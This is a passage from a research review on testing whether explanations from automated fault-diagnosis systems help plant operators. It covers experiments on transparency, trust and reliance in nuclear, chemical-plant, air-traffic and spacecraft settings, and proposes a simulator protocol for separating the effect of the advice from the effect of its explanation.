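The bearing reports include a physical check that can expose some errors. Damage to a bearing's outer ring causes impacts at a frequency that an engineer can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed. Chen and colleagues' neural network names the fault and also estimates this frequency from the vibrations, and the report gives both the estimate and the calculated value. In one example, the estimate was 74.63 hertz and the calculated value was 76.32 hertz, close enough to support the diagnosis.

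On one test dataset, 0.03 percent of fault diagnoses were wrong when the two frequencies were within 5 hertz of each other, and 15 percent were wrong when they were more than 20 hertz apart. A large gap is therefore a reason to doubt a diagnosis, even if the text is fluent and the classifier's confidence is high. However, the same network produces the diagnosis and the estimate, so both can be wrong at the same time. The check also does not apply when the network classifies a damaged bearing as healthy, which happened 182 times in that dataset.

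## Measuring whether explanations help operators diagnose and act

An explanation can be faithful and clearly worded without helping the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to test people on a simulated plant and record what they do. Hanna and colleagues' replay of the Three Mile Island accident involved no operators, so it shows how early the system reached its advice but not whether anyone would have understood or followed it.

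### Separating the explanation from the advice

The simplest experiment compares operators who use the diagnostic system with operators who have only their usual instruments. If those with the system do better, the benefit may come entirely from its conclusions. An operator who reads "the relief valve is stuck open" knows which valve to close, even without an explanation. To measure the effect of the explanations, the experiment also needs a group that receives the same conclusions without them.

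| Group | What the operators see |
|---|---|
| A | Their usual instruments |
| B | The instruments and the system's advice |
| C | The instruments, the same advice and the explanation |

If A, B and C also stand for each group's share of correct diagnoses, then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

C − A is the effect of the whole tool, B − A is the effect of the advice, and C − B is the effect of the explanation. Suppose groups A, B and C diagnose 50, 75 and 80 percent of the faults correctly. A study with only groups A and C would report a gain of 30 points, of which the explanation contributed five.

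Some scenarios should include wrong advice. In the Three Mile Island replay, the system correctly concluded that the relief valve was stuck open, but at second 1,201 it wrongly concluded that a feedwater valve was closed. Operators who simply follow the advice about the relief valve will be right in both group B and group C, so the explanation cannot improve their score. An explanation could help with the feedwater valve by revealing that the system had only inferred the valve's position.

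Finding enough participants is difficult. Licensed operators are scarce and work in crews, so three people who diagnose a fault together provide one result. By a standard calculation, an experiment with one scenario per crew would need about 80 crews in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 60 to 80 percent. Students are easier to recruit, but they may not know enough about a plant to notice a flaw in an explanation.

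Researchers need fewer people if everyone works under every condition. Converse (1995) compared paper procedures with computerised ones by training eight teams of two licensed operators on both and having each team run a scaled-down reactor facility both ways. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used a similar design with 24 aviators to vary both how much they could see of an automated system's state and reasons and whether they chose when to hand over control to it. Such designs need different scenarios of equal difficulty, in a varied order, or people will do better on the later ones through practice.

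No single measurement is enough:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Ask what has failed before the operator acts | Operators can repeat the system's answer without understanding it |
| Time | Count from the start of the fault to the diagnosis or action | Leaving out people who never succeed makes a group look faster |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index: ratings of mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration | Depends on how people judge their own effort |
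| Self-rated awareness | Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire after each scenario | People may not know what they missed |
| Tested awareness | Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), questions about the plant during the scenario | The questions can interrupt people or direct their attention |
| Bodily signs of effort or stress | Heart rate, pupil size, skin conductance | Other things affect them too |

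### Comparing a tool with no tool

Many studies of operator support have only groups A and C. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* (Chuang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2012) compared operators' original way of diagnosing faults with one that included an expert system. The system made diagnosis easier and reduced errors by quickly suggesting which written procedures were likely to apply.

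*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a related 2024 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators. With a support system for choosing abnormal operating procedures, they made 25 percent fewer errors, took 25 percent less time, were 18 percent more accurate and had a lower mental workload.

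These figures measure the effect of the whole system. All of that effect could come from the system quickly suggesting the right procedure, so neither comparison shows how much the explanation contributed.

Comparing only a transparent aid with no aid can make a gain from the advice look like an effect of the explanation. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports an experiment outside process control in which participants made decisions in a changing situation, with or without an automated aid. The aid improved their performance, although they still did worse than the aid would have done alone. Making the aid more transparent had no significant effect on any measure of performance. When the researchers took the aid away, they found that the participants had learned little about doing the task themselves.

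### The simulated formaldehyde plant

A group of European researchers studied several kinds of support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper |
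| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen, with AI support |

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. After an hour of training, they spent an hour on three scenarios of increasing difficulty:

1. The pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand.
2. The nitrogen valve itself fails, and the participant has to work this out and switch to a backup system.
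3. A temperature controller fails, along with the manual control for the cooling water. The participant has to call a supervisor and keep watch on the reactor's temperature.

The AI support combined a probabilistic model, built from the plant's physical equations, with machine learning. It named the fault, recommended an action and warned of possible consequences. In the first scenario, for example, it advised switching to manual control and setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

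Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows what this package added to on-screen procedures, but not whether the named fault and the warnings mattered, because no group received the recommended action alone.

In the first two scenarios, the 25 participants with the AI support acted faster and performed better overall than the 23 without it. In the third, the differences were not significant.

The groups rated their own awareness about equally on the SART questionnaire. But when researchers questioned them during the scenarios, the participants with AI support scored significantly lower on monitoring the plant and on what they were doing about the problem. Their planning scores did not differ significantly. They had acted faster but understood the situation less well, possibly because a written procedure, unlike a direct recommendation, makes people read the instruments. Abbas and colleagues, who analysed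 data from 47 participants, report that the support increased awareness in these scenarios, but also warn that it could reduce awareness and lead people to rely on it too much.

The evidence on workload is also mixed. Overall scores on the NASA index did not differ significantly, and of its six ratings only frustration was significantly lower with the support. Heart rates were slightly lower, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another).

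In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants, adjusting for differences that existed before the scenarios began. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly with the AI support, but pupils were significantly smaller (p = 0.0029), which they interpret as a sign of lower mental effort. The pupil result would remain significant after correcting for testing four measures. However, pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI support changed what was on the screen.

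Another complication is that many participants with the AI support made little use of it. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several participants did not notice the suggestions at first and that many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. The average for group 4 therefore understates what the support did for people who used it. Leaving out the non-users would not solve this, because those who chose to use the support may have differed from them in skill or confidence.

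Details of the display also affected the results. One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An evaluator testing explanations could easily mistake such an error for a failure to understand the plant.

### A chatbot and a dashboard with the same data

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, recruited managers online from manufacturing and related industries and gave each either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Both used the same year of simulated machine data, including alarms and maintenance records, so only the way people accessed the information differed. Of the 185 people who finished, the researchers excluded 51, mostly for ignoring instructions or failing attention checks, which left 134.

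Each manager completed three tasks, each of which required combining more pieces of information than the last. The table compares the results for the chatbot with those for the dashboard.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload (NASA index) | Lower overall, but the advantage shrank as tasks became harder |
| Time | Shorter on the easier tasks, but the advantage shrank as tasks became harder |
| Accuracy | No consistent difference |
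| Willingness to rely on it alone for later decisions | No preference for the chatbot |

Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people the work of finding information, while complex decisions benefit from having all the evidence in view. But every manager did the tasks in the same order, from easiest to hardest, because each built on the one before. The chatbot's advantage may therefore have shrunk partly because managers were getting used to the dashboard.

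This result is evidence about what form a diagnostic system's answer should take, not about how useful its reasons are. It gives some support to keeping the readings on the screen when a language model puts a diagnosis into words. The managers also worked with fixed data, whereas an operator's readings change while they ask about them.

### Licensed operators in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory and Argonne tested their support system with operators from a real plant. The system uses a plant diagram to show diagnoses from PRO-AID, Argonne's program based on physical balances. It highlights suspect components in yellow-green and displays a computerised procedure with live readings next to the steps. Menser (2024), in *Staying Ahead of the Curve*, writes that the system is meant to keep the many small tasks in operators' jobs from making them fall behind events.

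*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) reports two rounds of tests with nine licensed operators from the same plant. In August 2016, two crews of three worked in a full-scale simulator set up like their own control room. They dealt with a failed temperature controller three times, once on their existing control boards, once on modern digital boards, and once with the support system. The failure closed valves and stopped the flow of *letdown*, water that the plant draws from the primary loop for cleaning.

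This design could have separated the effects of the support system and the digital displays, but not those of PRO-AID's diagnosis and the procedure that came with it. However, Ulrich and colleagues did not publish error rates or scores for workload or awareness, because they thought such figures had limited value with so few participants. Instead, an independent specialist led a discussion after each scenario, asking the same questions each time.

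A third crew took part in August 2017, when PRO-AID was connected to the simulator and diagnosed faults live. In one scenario, the letdown line developed a small leak. PRO-AID detected a fault within 18 seconds, while the plant's alarms would have taken 26 minutes. These times compare the program with alarm thresholds and do not measure operators' performance. PRO-AID could not tell whether the fault was a leak or a blockage, or locate it exactly.

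In another scenario, a seal on a reactor coolant pump leaked too slowly to set off an alarm. PRO-AID found the fault within a few seconds, and the operators diagnosed the leak within two minutes by checking the pressures around the seal. No crew faced this leak without the system, so their time can't be compared with that of an unaided crew, but without an alarm such a crew would have had little reason to look for a leak.

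The operators' comments are the most useful evidence here about explanations. They wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its diagnoses so they could check them. In the leak scenario, they worried that the highlighted components might draw attention to the wrong information, and said the display should point them to the reduced letdown flow. In effect, they wanted the evidence as well as the suspected location. They also worried that a wrong diagnosis could keep them from looking for the real fault.

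Ulrich and colleagues made a comparison similar to the one between groups B and C, using a simpler version of the system for the turbine controls. When a valve's reported position did not match the steam flow, one version of the display described the problem in words, and another added a graph of the mismatch. The operators strongly preferred the version with the graph, but the study did not measure whether it made them faster or more accurate.

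### The same advice with more or less explanation

Other researchers have measured performance while changing only how much people can see of an automated adviser, which they call *transparency*. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed missions by uninhabited vehicles and decided whether to agree with automated advice, each working with both low and high transparency. With high transparency, their decisions about the advice were more accurate and faster, and they perceived a lower workload. Both conditions included advice, so the improvement came from the added information.

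This result does not always hold. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of task and found that higher transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate. Letting people choose how much to see did not help either.

Overall, the experiments favour transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed, and also improved awareness. But "transparency" covers several kinds of information, including the raw data behind the advice, the system's confidence and a description of how its algorithm works. An average over all of them cannot show how much a derivation would help an operator.

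Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, were more sceptical about an influential framework from US military research for deciding what to show. In tests of the framework, performance did not always improve as predicted, and the effects on workload were mostly weak. One experiment found small gains in awareness and another found none. The displays were also inconsistent because designers put the same type of information at different levels of the framework.

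### Three experiments with nuclear crews

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room. They call a system transparent if operators can observe its responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly on their displays.

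In the first two experiments, the researchers made the automation of individual components more visible, including controllers, interlocks (which block an action until it is safe), protections that trip equipment, and small automatic programs. Such automation can easily confuse a crew. For example, a pump that will not start may be broken or blocked by an interlock, and the two call for different responses. The relief valve's light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

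Crews in both experiments performed better with the more transparent displays. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) note in their review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, that the crews responded faster. The review covers only experiments that compared degrees of transparency, so this benefit came from what the operators could see, not from the automation itself.

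In the third experiment, the automation took control of the plant and carried out procedure steps, while separate displays showed what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits. They concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with automation that acts as an agent.

One possible reason is the operators' role. An operator is still running the plant when an interlock blocks a pump and can use the information immediately, but mainly watches when a program carries out the procedure. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the most promising results where people responded to a system's proposals or supervised the system, and did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored it.

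Where the information appears also matters. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that the effects of transparency varied with how well designers had built it into the displays people already used. A crew that has to check a separate screen to follow the automation may not check it often, or may lose track of the plant while doing so.

A third difficulty applies to all realistic tests. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that expert participants and realistic simulators make it hard to define neat levels of transparency. Changing the displays for a whole plant alters many things at once, whereas a laboratory task can add one line of reasoning to one piece of advice. The benefit may also have been too small to detect in the third experiment.

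The three experiments cannot show which of these reasons is right, because the type of automation and the type of display changed together. A further experiment could keep the automated procedures but show their progress on the main plant displays. If the benefit returned, the separate screens were probably the reason it had disappeared.

The answer matters for diagnostic systems because they fall between the two kinds of automation. They draw conclusions about the whole plant, as an agent does, but leave the operator to act. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe say a key question for plants considering such a system is how much of its logic operators need to understand. None of the three experiments tested giving operators reasons for a diagnosis, so no one has yet compared groups B and C using licensed crews and faults like those at Three Mile Island.

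## Measuring whether operators trust the answers to the right degree

The licensed operators who tried PRO-AID in Idaho worried that a wrong diagnosis could keep them from looking for the real fault. An explanation might reduce that danger by exposing a weak step in the reasoning, or increase it by making the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Many studies of "trust" in automated advice cannot show which happens, because researchers use the word for several different measurements.

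| Measurement | How researchers obtain it | Example from the Three Mile Island replay |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask people whether they trust the system | An operator calls the system reliable |
| Acceptance | Count how often people follow its advice | An operator follows all the advice about valves |
| Appropriate reliance | Count how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice | An operator closes the relief valve's block valve as advised, but rejects the advice at second 1,201 to open a feedwater valve that is already open |

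Only appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice was right.

### A hundred pieces of advice

Suppose an operator in a simulator receives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that rejecting right advice is always a mistake and that an operator who rejects wrong advice always finds the right action. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
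|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 6 | 16 |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 74 | 88 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 + 14 = 82 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

With explanations, the number of answers operators accept rises from 74 to 88, but the number of correct decisions falls from 82 to 76. An operator who accepted every answer would have been right 80 times.

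More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the operator follows, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the operator follows. The share of correct decisions is

*C* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

If explanations change *a* by Δ*a* and *w* by Δ*w*, they change *C* by

Δ*C* = *p*Δ*a* − (1 − *p*)Δ*w*

In the example, *a* rises from 85 to 90 percent and *w* from 30 to 80 percent, so Δ*C* = 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.50 = −0.06.

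With a more reliable system, the overall share of correct decisions would not reveal the same harm. If 99 percent of the advice were right, the same changes in *a* and *w* would raise that share by about 4.5 percentage points, even though the operator would now follow most of the wrong advice. In a plant, the rare cases of wrong advice may matter more than all the others. Trying to open a valve that is already open wastes a little time, but following wrong advice to cut the high-pressure injection could destroy a reactor core.

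Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found a milder version of this pattern. They asked 45 people to imagine they had diabetes and to choose insulin doses with advice from a system that used partly incorrect if-then rules and was right in two thirds of cases. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw the deciding rule, for example that the dose was low because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have been normal if it had been above 30. A third group saw similar past cases. Everyone practised on 18 cases with feedback, then judged 30 more.

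Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither led to significantly more correct decisions. The effect of the if-then explanations was only just significant (p = 0.049) after the researchers excluded one participant who followed the advice just a third of the time. They also counted accepted advice together whether it was right or wrong, so their figures do not show how much of the increase came from people following wrong advice. People's ratings of their own ability to tell when the adviser was right did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made.

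In a separate experiment with another 45 people, if-then explanations helped participants identify the factor that had decided the advice, but did not help them predict the adviser's answer in new situations. Participants still felt they understood the system better. Several wanted to know the reason behind a rule, which a justification provides.

### Why justifications persuade

Ye and Johnson (1995) compared traces, justifications and strategy explanations in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that diagnosed auditing problems. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to them, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

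This is an advantage when people distrust a system that is right. But a justification supports a rule in general, so it can be just as persuasive when the system has applied the rule to a false fact. "A closed feedwater valve keeps water out of the steam generator" is true whether or not the valve is closed. An operator who found this sentence convincing at second 1,201 would have been more likely to follow the mistaken advice. A justification that also stated the assumption, here that a shortage of water means the valve is closed, would give the operator something to check.

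A larger experiment also found that justifications had the strongest influence on users. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, had 260 students use a simulated expert system that matched products with manufacturing processes. Traces helped users duplicate the system's reasoning, while justifications led them to accept its conclusions. Justifications also improved ratings of unrelated qualities, such as how easy the system was to use. A researcher who relied on such ratings could mistake users' general liking of the system for a judgement of its accuracy.

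Everett also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request. Having to press even a single key could affect whether people looked at an explanation. An operator in a control room might therefore accept advice without opening the explanation that would have raised doubts about it.

Neither experiment can show how plant operators would respond under time pressure. An auditor in a laboratory can read a justification without interruption, while an operator has to read it as alarms arrive and the plant changes. The operator might skip the explanation or read just enough to feel reassured. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. Some control-room decisions are easier to verify. If closing the block valve stops the fall in pressure, for instance, the operator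 has evidence within minutes that the diagnosis was right.

### What people say about their trust

Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations raise stated trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations of programs that choose actions from a tree of goals and plans. As in a rule-based diagnostic system, people write the conditions in these programs, so software can read the reasons for an action directly from the program. The 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and received a full explanation of each action, a shorter contrastive one, or none.

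People who received contrastive explanations reported more trust than those who received full ones, but neither group differed significantly from people given no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, participants given full explanations were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than those given none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. Because the systems tested were trustworthy, the results do not show whether any of the explanations would have helped people notice a mistake.

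The same experiment shows that stated trust can be unstable. Winikoff asked about it twice, with a single question after each scenario and a longer questionnaire for each system. Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who passed the attention checks because their answers differed by at least two points on a ten-point scale. Among the rest, trust in each system was correlated with trust in technology generally (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone). A trust questionnaire therefore partly measures the person's general attitude to technology.

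The trust people report can also fail to reflect how accurate a system is. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an assistant for diagnosing spacecraft faults. Each person used a version with high, medium or low accuracy, in one session with explanations and in another without. The assistant, Daphne-AT, answers mostly from a knowledge graph built from written procedures (Selva, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*).

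People diagnosed more successfully and reported more trust when they had explanations. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence in their own answers, but had no significant effect on their trust in the assistant. With only 30 people divided among three levels of accuracy, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a trust score to judge whether operators have noticed that a system is unreliable.

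Expert users' statements have the same limitation. Robatto Simard (2024) tested maintenance software with nine experts from five Canadian mines, who said they would rely on its predictions if it explained them suitably. This is useful for deciding what to build, but people who are willing to rely on well-explained predictions may also rely on a wrong prediction that is explained well.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Wrong advice in air traffic control can be as dangerous as in a power plant. A program proposed new routes for aircraft that were getting too close together. It used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate routes and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones, so the explanation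 described neither rules nor a learned model.

One display showed only the proposed solution. The other added a heatmap of the routes the program had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. A controller could use the heatmap to see why an aircraft should turn right rather than left.

| Measure | Result with the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) |
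| Workload, from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) |
| Expected effect on work performance | No significant difference |
| "Acceptance", from brain activity | No significant difference (p = 0.070) |

"Acceptance" here means a difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to approach or withdraw from something. It does not mean that controllers followed advice, and none of the four measures shows whether they would have rejected a bad route.

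The interviews also make the result for willingness harder to interpret. The experienced controllers ended up preferring the display without the heatmap, which they thought could clutter the screen and hide important information. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the program proposed something different. The experiment did not separate cases where the program was right, and this doubt would be helpful, from cases where it was wrong and the doubt would be harmful.

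### Telling right advice from wrong

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, did separate them. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, starting to malfunction or failing. A decision aid also gave an answer each time. The aid was a simplified imitation of a machine-learning model, and its explanations were if-then rules taken from the model, the weight it gave to each measurement, or both.

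Each student judged 48 cases, 12 with each kind of explanation and 12 with none. The aid was wrong in eight cases, two in each set of 12. In four of these it used the wrong measurements, and in the other four it gave the measurements the wrong weights. The researchers had taught the students which measurements and weights were correct, so an attentive student could have found these errors in the explanation.

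The explanations did not significantly affect how often students correctly followed or correctly rejected the aid, or their stated trust, workload or response time. But with only two errors per set, the experiment could not measure rejection precisely. For the if-then rules, the published estimate is compatible with odds of correct rejection anywhere from about half to about three times those without an explanation.

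A later experiment on the same kind of task had a better result. *Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations* (Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson, 2023) studied people maintaining a hydraulic system with advice from a machine-learning model. According to Gentile's *Publications* page, 24 people took part. Normative explanations, which compare a case with a norm, helped participants decide faster and reduced their workload. Adding contrastive explanations also made participants better at distinguishing the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

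This is the best evidence here that an explanation can improve reliance as well as acceptance. A contrast may help because it shows how close the model came to a different answer, whereas an ordinary reason supports only the answer the model gave. But the experiment was small, and a follow-up with another 24 people suggests that adding more explanation has limited value. The follow-up included counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. These reduced false alarms, but Gentile describes the overall improvement in reliance as minor.

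A second experiment with the spacecraft assistant varied how uncertain its diagnosis was. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic explanation that gave qualitative likelihood scores with an advanced one that gave numerical scores and detailed justifications. People performed worse when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanation was especially helpful in those cases. An uncertain diagnosis can still be right, so this is weaker evidence about whether people reject wrong advice, but it suggests giving more detail when a diagnosis is less certain.

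The experiments explain different kinds of systems:

| What the explanations described | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, plans or stored knowledge, some of them in simulated systems | Ye and Johnson; Everett; van der Waa and colleagues; Winikoff; Dutta and colleagues (2025 and 2026) |
| A machine-learning model, or an imitation of one | Rajabiyazdi and colleagues; Gentile and colleagues |
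| A search through possible routes | Cartocci and colleagues |

The clearest improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones therefore comes from a learned model, and it might not carry over to a rule-based system because the two tend to fail in different ways. A learned model can give weight to an irrelevant measurement, and an explanation can reveal that. A rule-based system is more likely to apply sensible rules to a false fact or to lack the rule it needs, and a faithful explanation may not reveal either problem.

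### Trust as a goal in nuclear plants

Nuclear researchers often present explanations as a way to earn operators' trust. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee start from a neural network that diagnoses abnormal plant conditions. Their method calculates how much each plant reading contributed to a diagnosis, and a second model uses these contributions to assess whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. Shin and Lee want operators to be able to decide for themselves even when the network is wrong.

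Despite its title, the paper's abstract mentions no test with operators and no measurement of trust. The second model estimates whether a diagnosis deserves trust, but this does not show whether operators would respond sensibly to the estimate. They might ignore a warning, or stop checking diagnoses that carry none. The second model could also be wrong about the same unusual fault that the first misdiagnosed.

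In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, want to support *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. They reviewed earlier research with language models in mind, such as a chat interface that operators could ask about the state of the plant. They list factors related to trust, including the system's trustworthiness and performance, the operator's skill and the perceived risk. The review is meant to guide later models and designs and does not include a new experiment.

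Calibrated trust would have prevented some of the harm in the table of 100 cases, but it is not enough for appropriate reliance. An operator who correctly believes that 80 percent of the advice is right still does not know which 20 of the 100 cases are wrong. Without more information, the operator does best by following all of the advice and being right 80 times. To do better, the operator needs information about the particular case. Shin and Lee's method tries to provide this by judging each diagnosis separately, and a good explanation graph could provide it by showing which facts a diagnosis depends on.

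### A protocol for testing explanations

A plant that wants to know whether explanations improve reliance could test them in its simulator as follows.

1. **Prepare right and wrong advice.** Include different kinds of error, such as a faulty sensor, an outdated conclusion, a missing rule and an inferred valve position. Generate the explanations with the real system so that they are as convincing as they would be in use. Have engineers agree on the correct action for each case beforehand.
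2. **Include enough wrong advice.** If ten crews each judge two wrong pieces of advice, the measured share they follow could be off by about 22 percentage points in either direction. With ten pieces each, the margin falls to about 10 points. Both figures treat every decision as independent, so the real margins would be wider.
3. **Train the crews.** Let them practise with feedback, and tell them that the system can be wrong. Do not reveal how many errors the test contains.
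4. **Record a first decision.** Show the readings and the advice without the explanation. Ask what has failed, what the crew would do and how confident they are.
5. **Show the explanation and record a second decision.** Log whether the crew opened each part of the explanation and how long they looked at it.
6. **Run a comparison group.** Give other crews the same pause and a second chance to decide, but no explanation. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra time to think.
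7. **Repeat some cases under realistic time pressure.** Keep the simulator running and show the advice and explanation together, because stopping to ask for two decisions makes the task easier. Compare these crews with others who receive only the advice.
8. **End with some cases without advice.** These show whether the crews can still diagnose faults themselves. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, an experiment with 628 people (2024) found that explaining how the AI's choice differed from a person's likely choice improved people's independent skills without making their decisions less accurate.

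Researchers can then count the changes between the first and second decisions:

| Advice | First decision | Second decision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Reject | Follow | Better |
| Right | Follow | Reject | Worse |
| Wrong | Follow | Reject | Better |
| Wrong | Reject | Follow | Worse |

Evaluators should report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and subtract the changes that also occurred in the comparison group. They should also record what crews did after rejecting wrong advice, since they may have chosen another wrong action. Errors that could damage the plant need a separate count, because an average would give them the same weight as harmless ones. Evaluators can add a trust questionnaire at the end to find out whether crews would be willing to use the system.

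The feedwater advice at second 1,201 would make a good test case. Suppose a crew agrees to open the valve, then reads that the system inferred the valve's position from a shortage of water. They could check the position on the control panel and reject the advice. If most crews still followed the advice after reading the explanation, the designers could put "position inferred, not measured" next to the recommendation and repeat the test with new crews.
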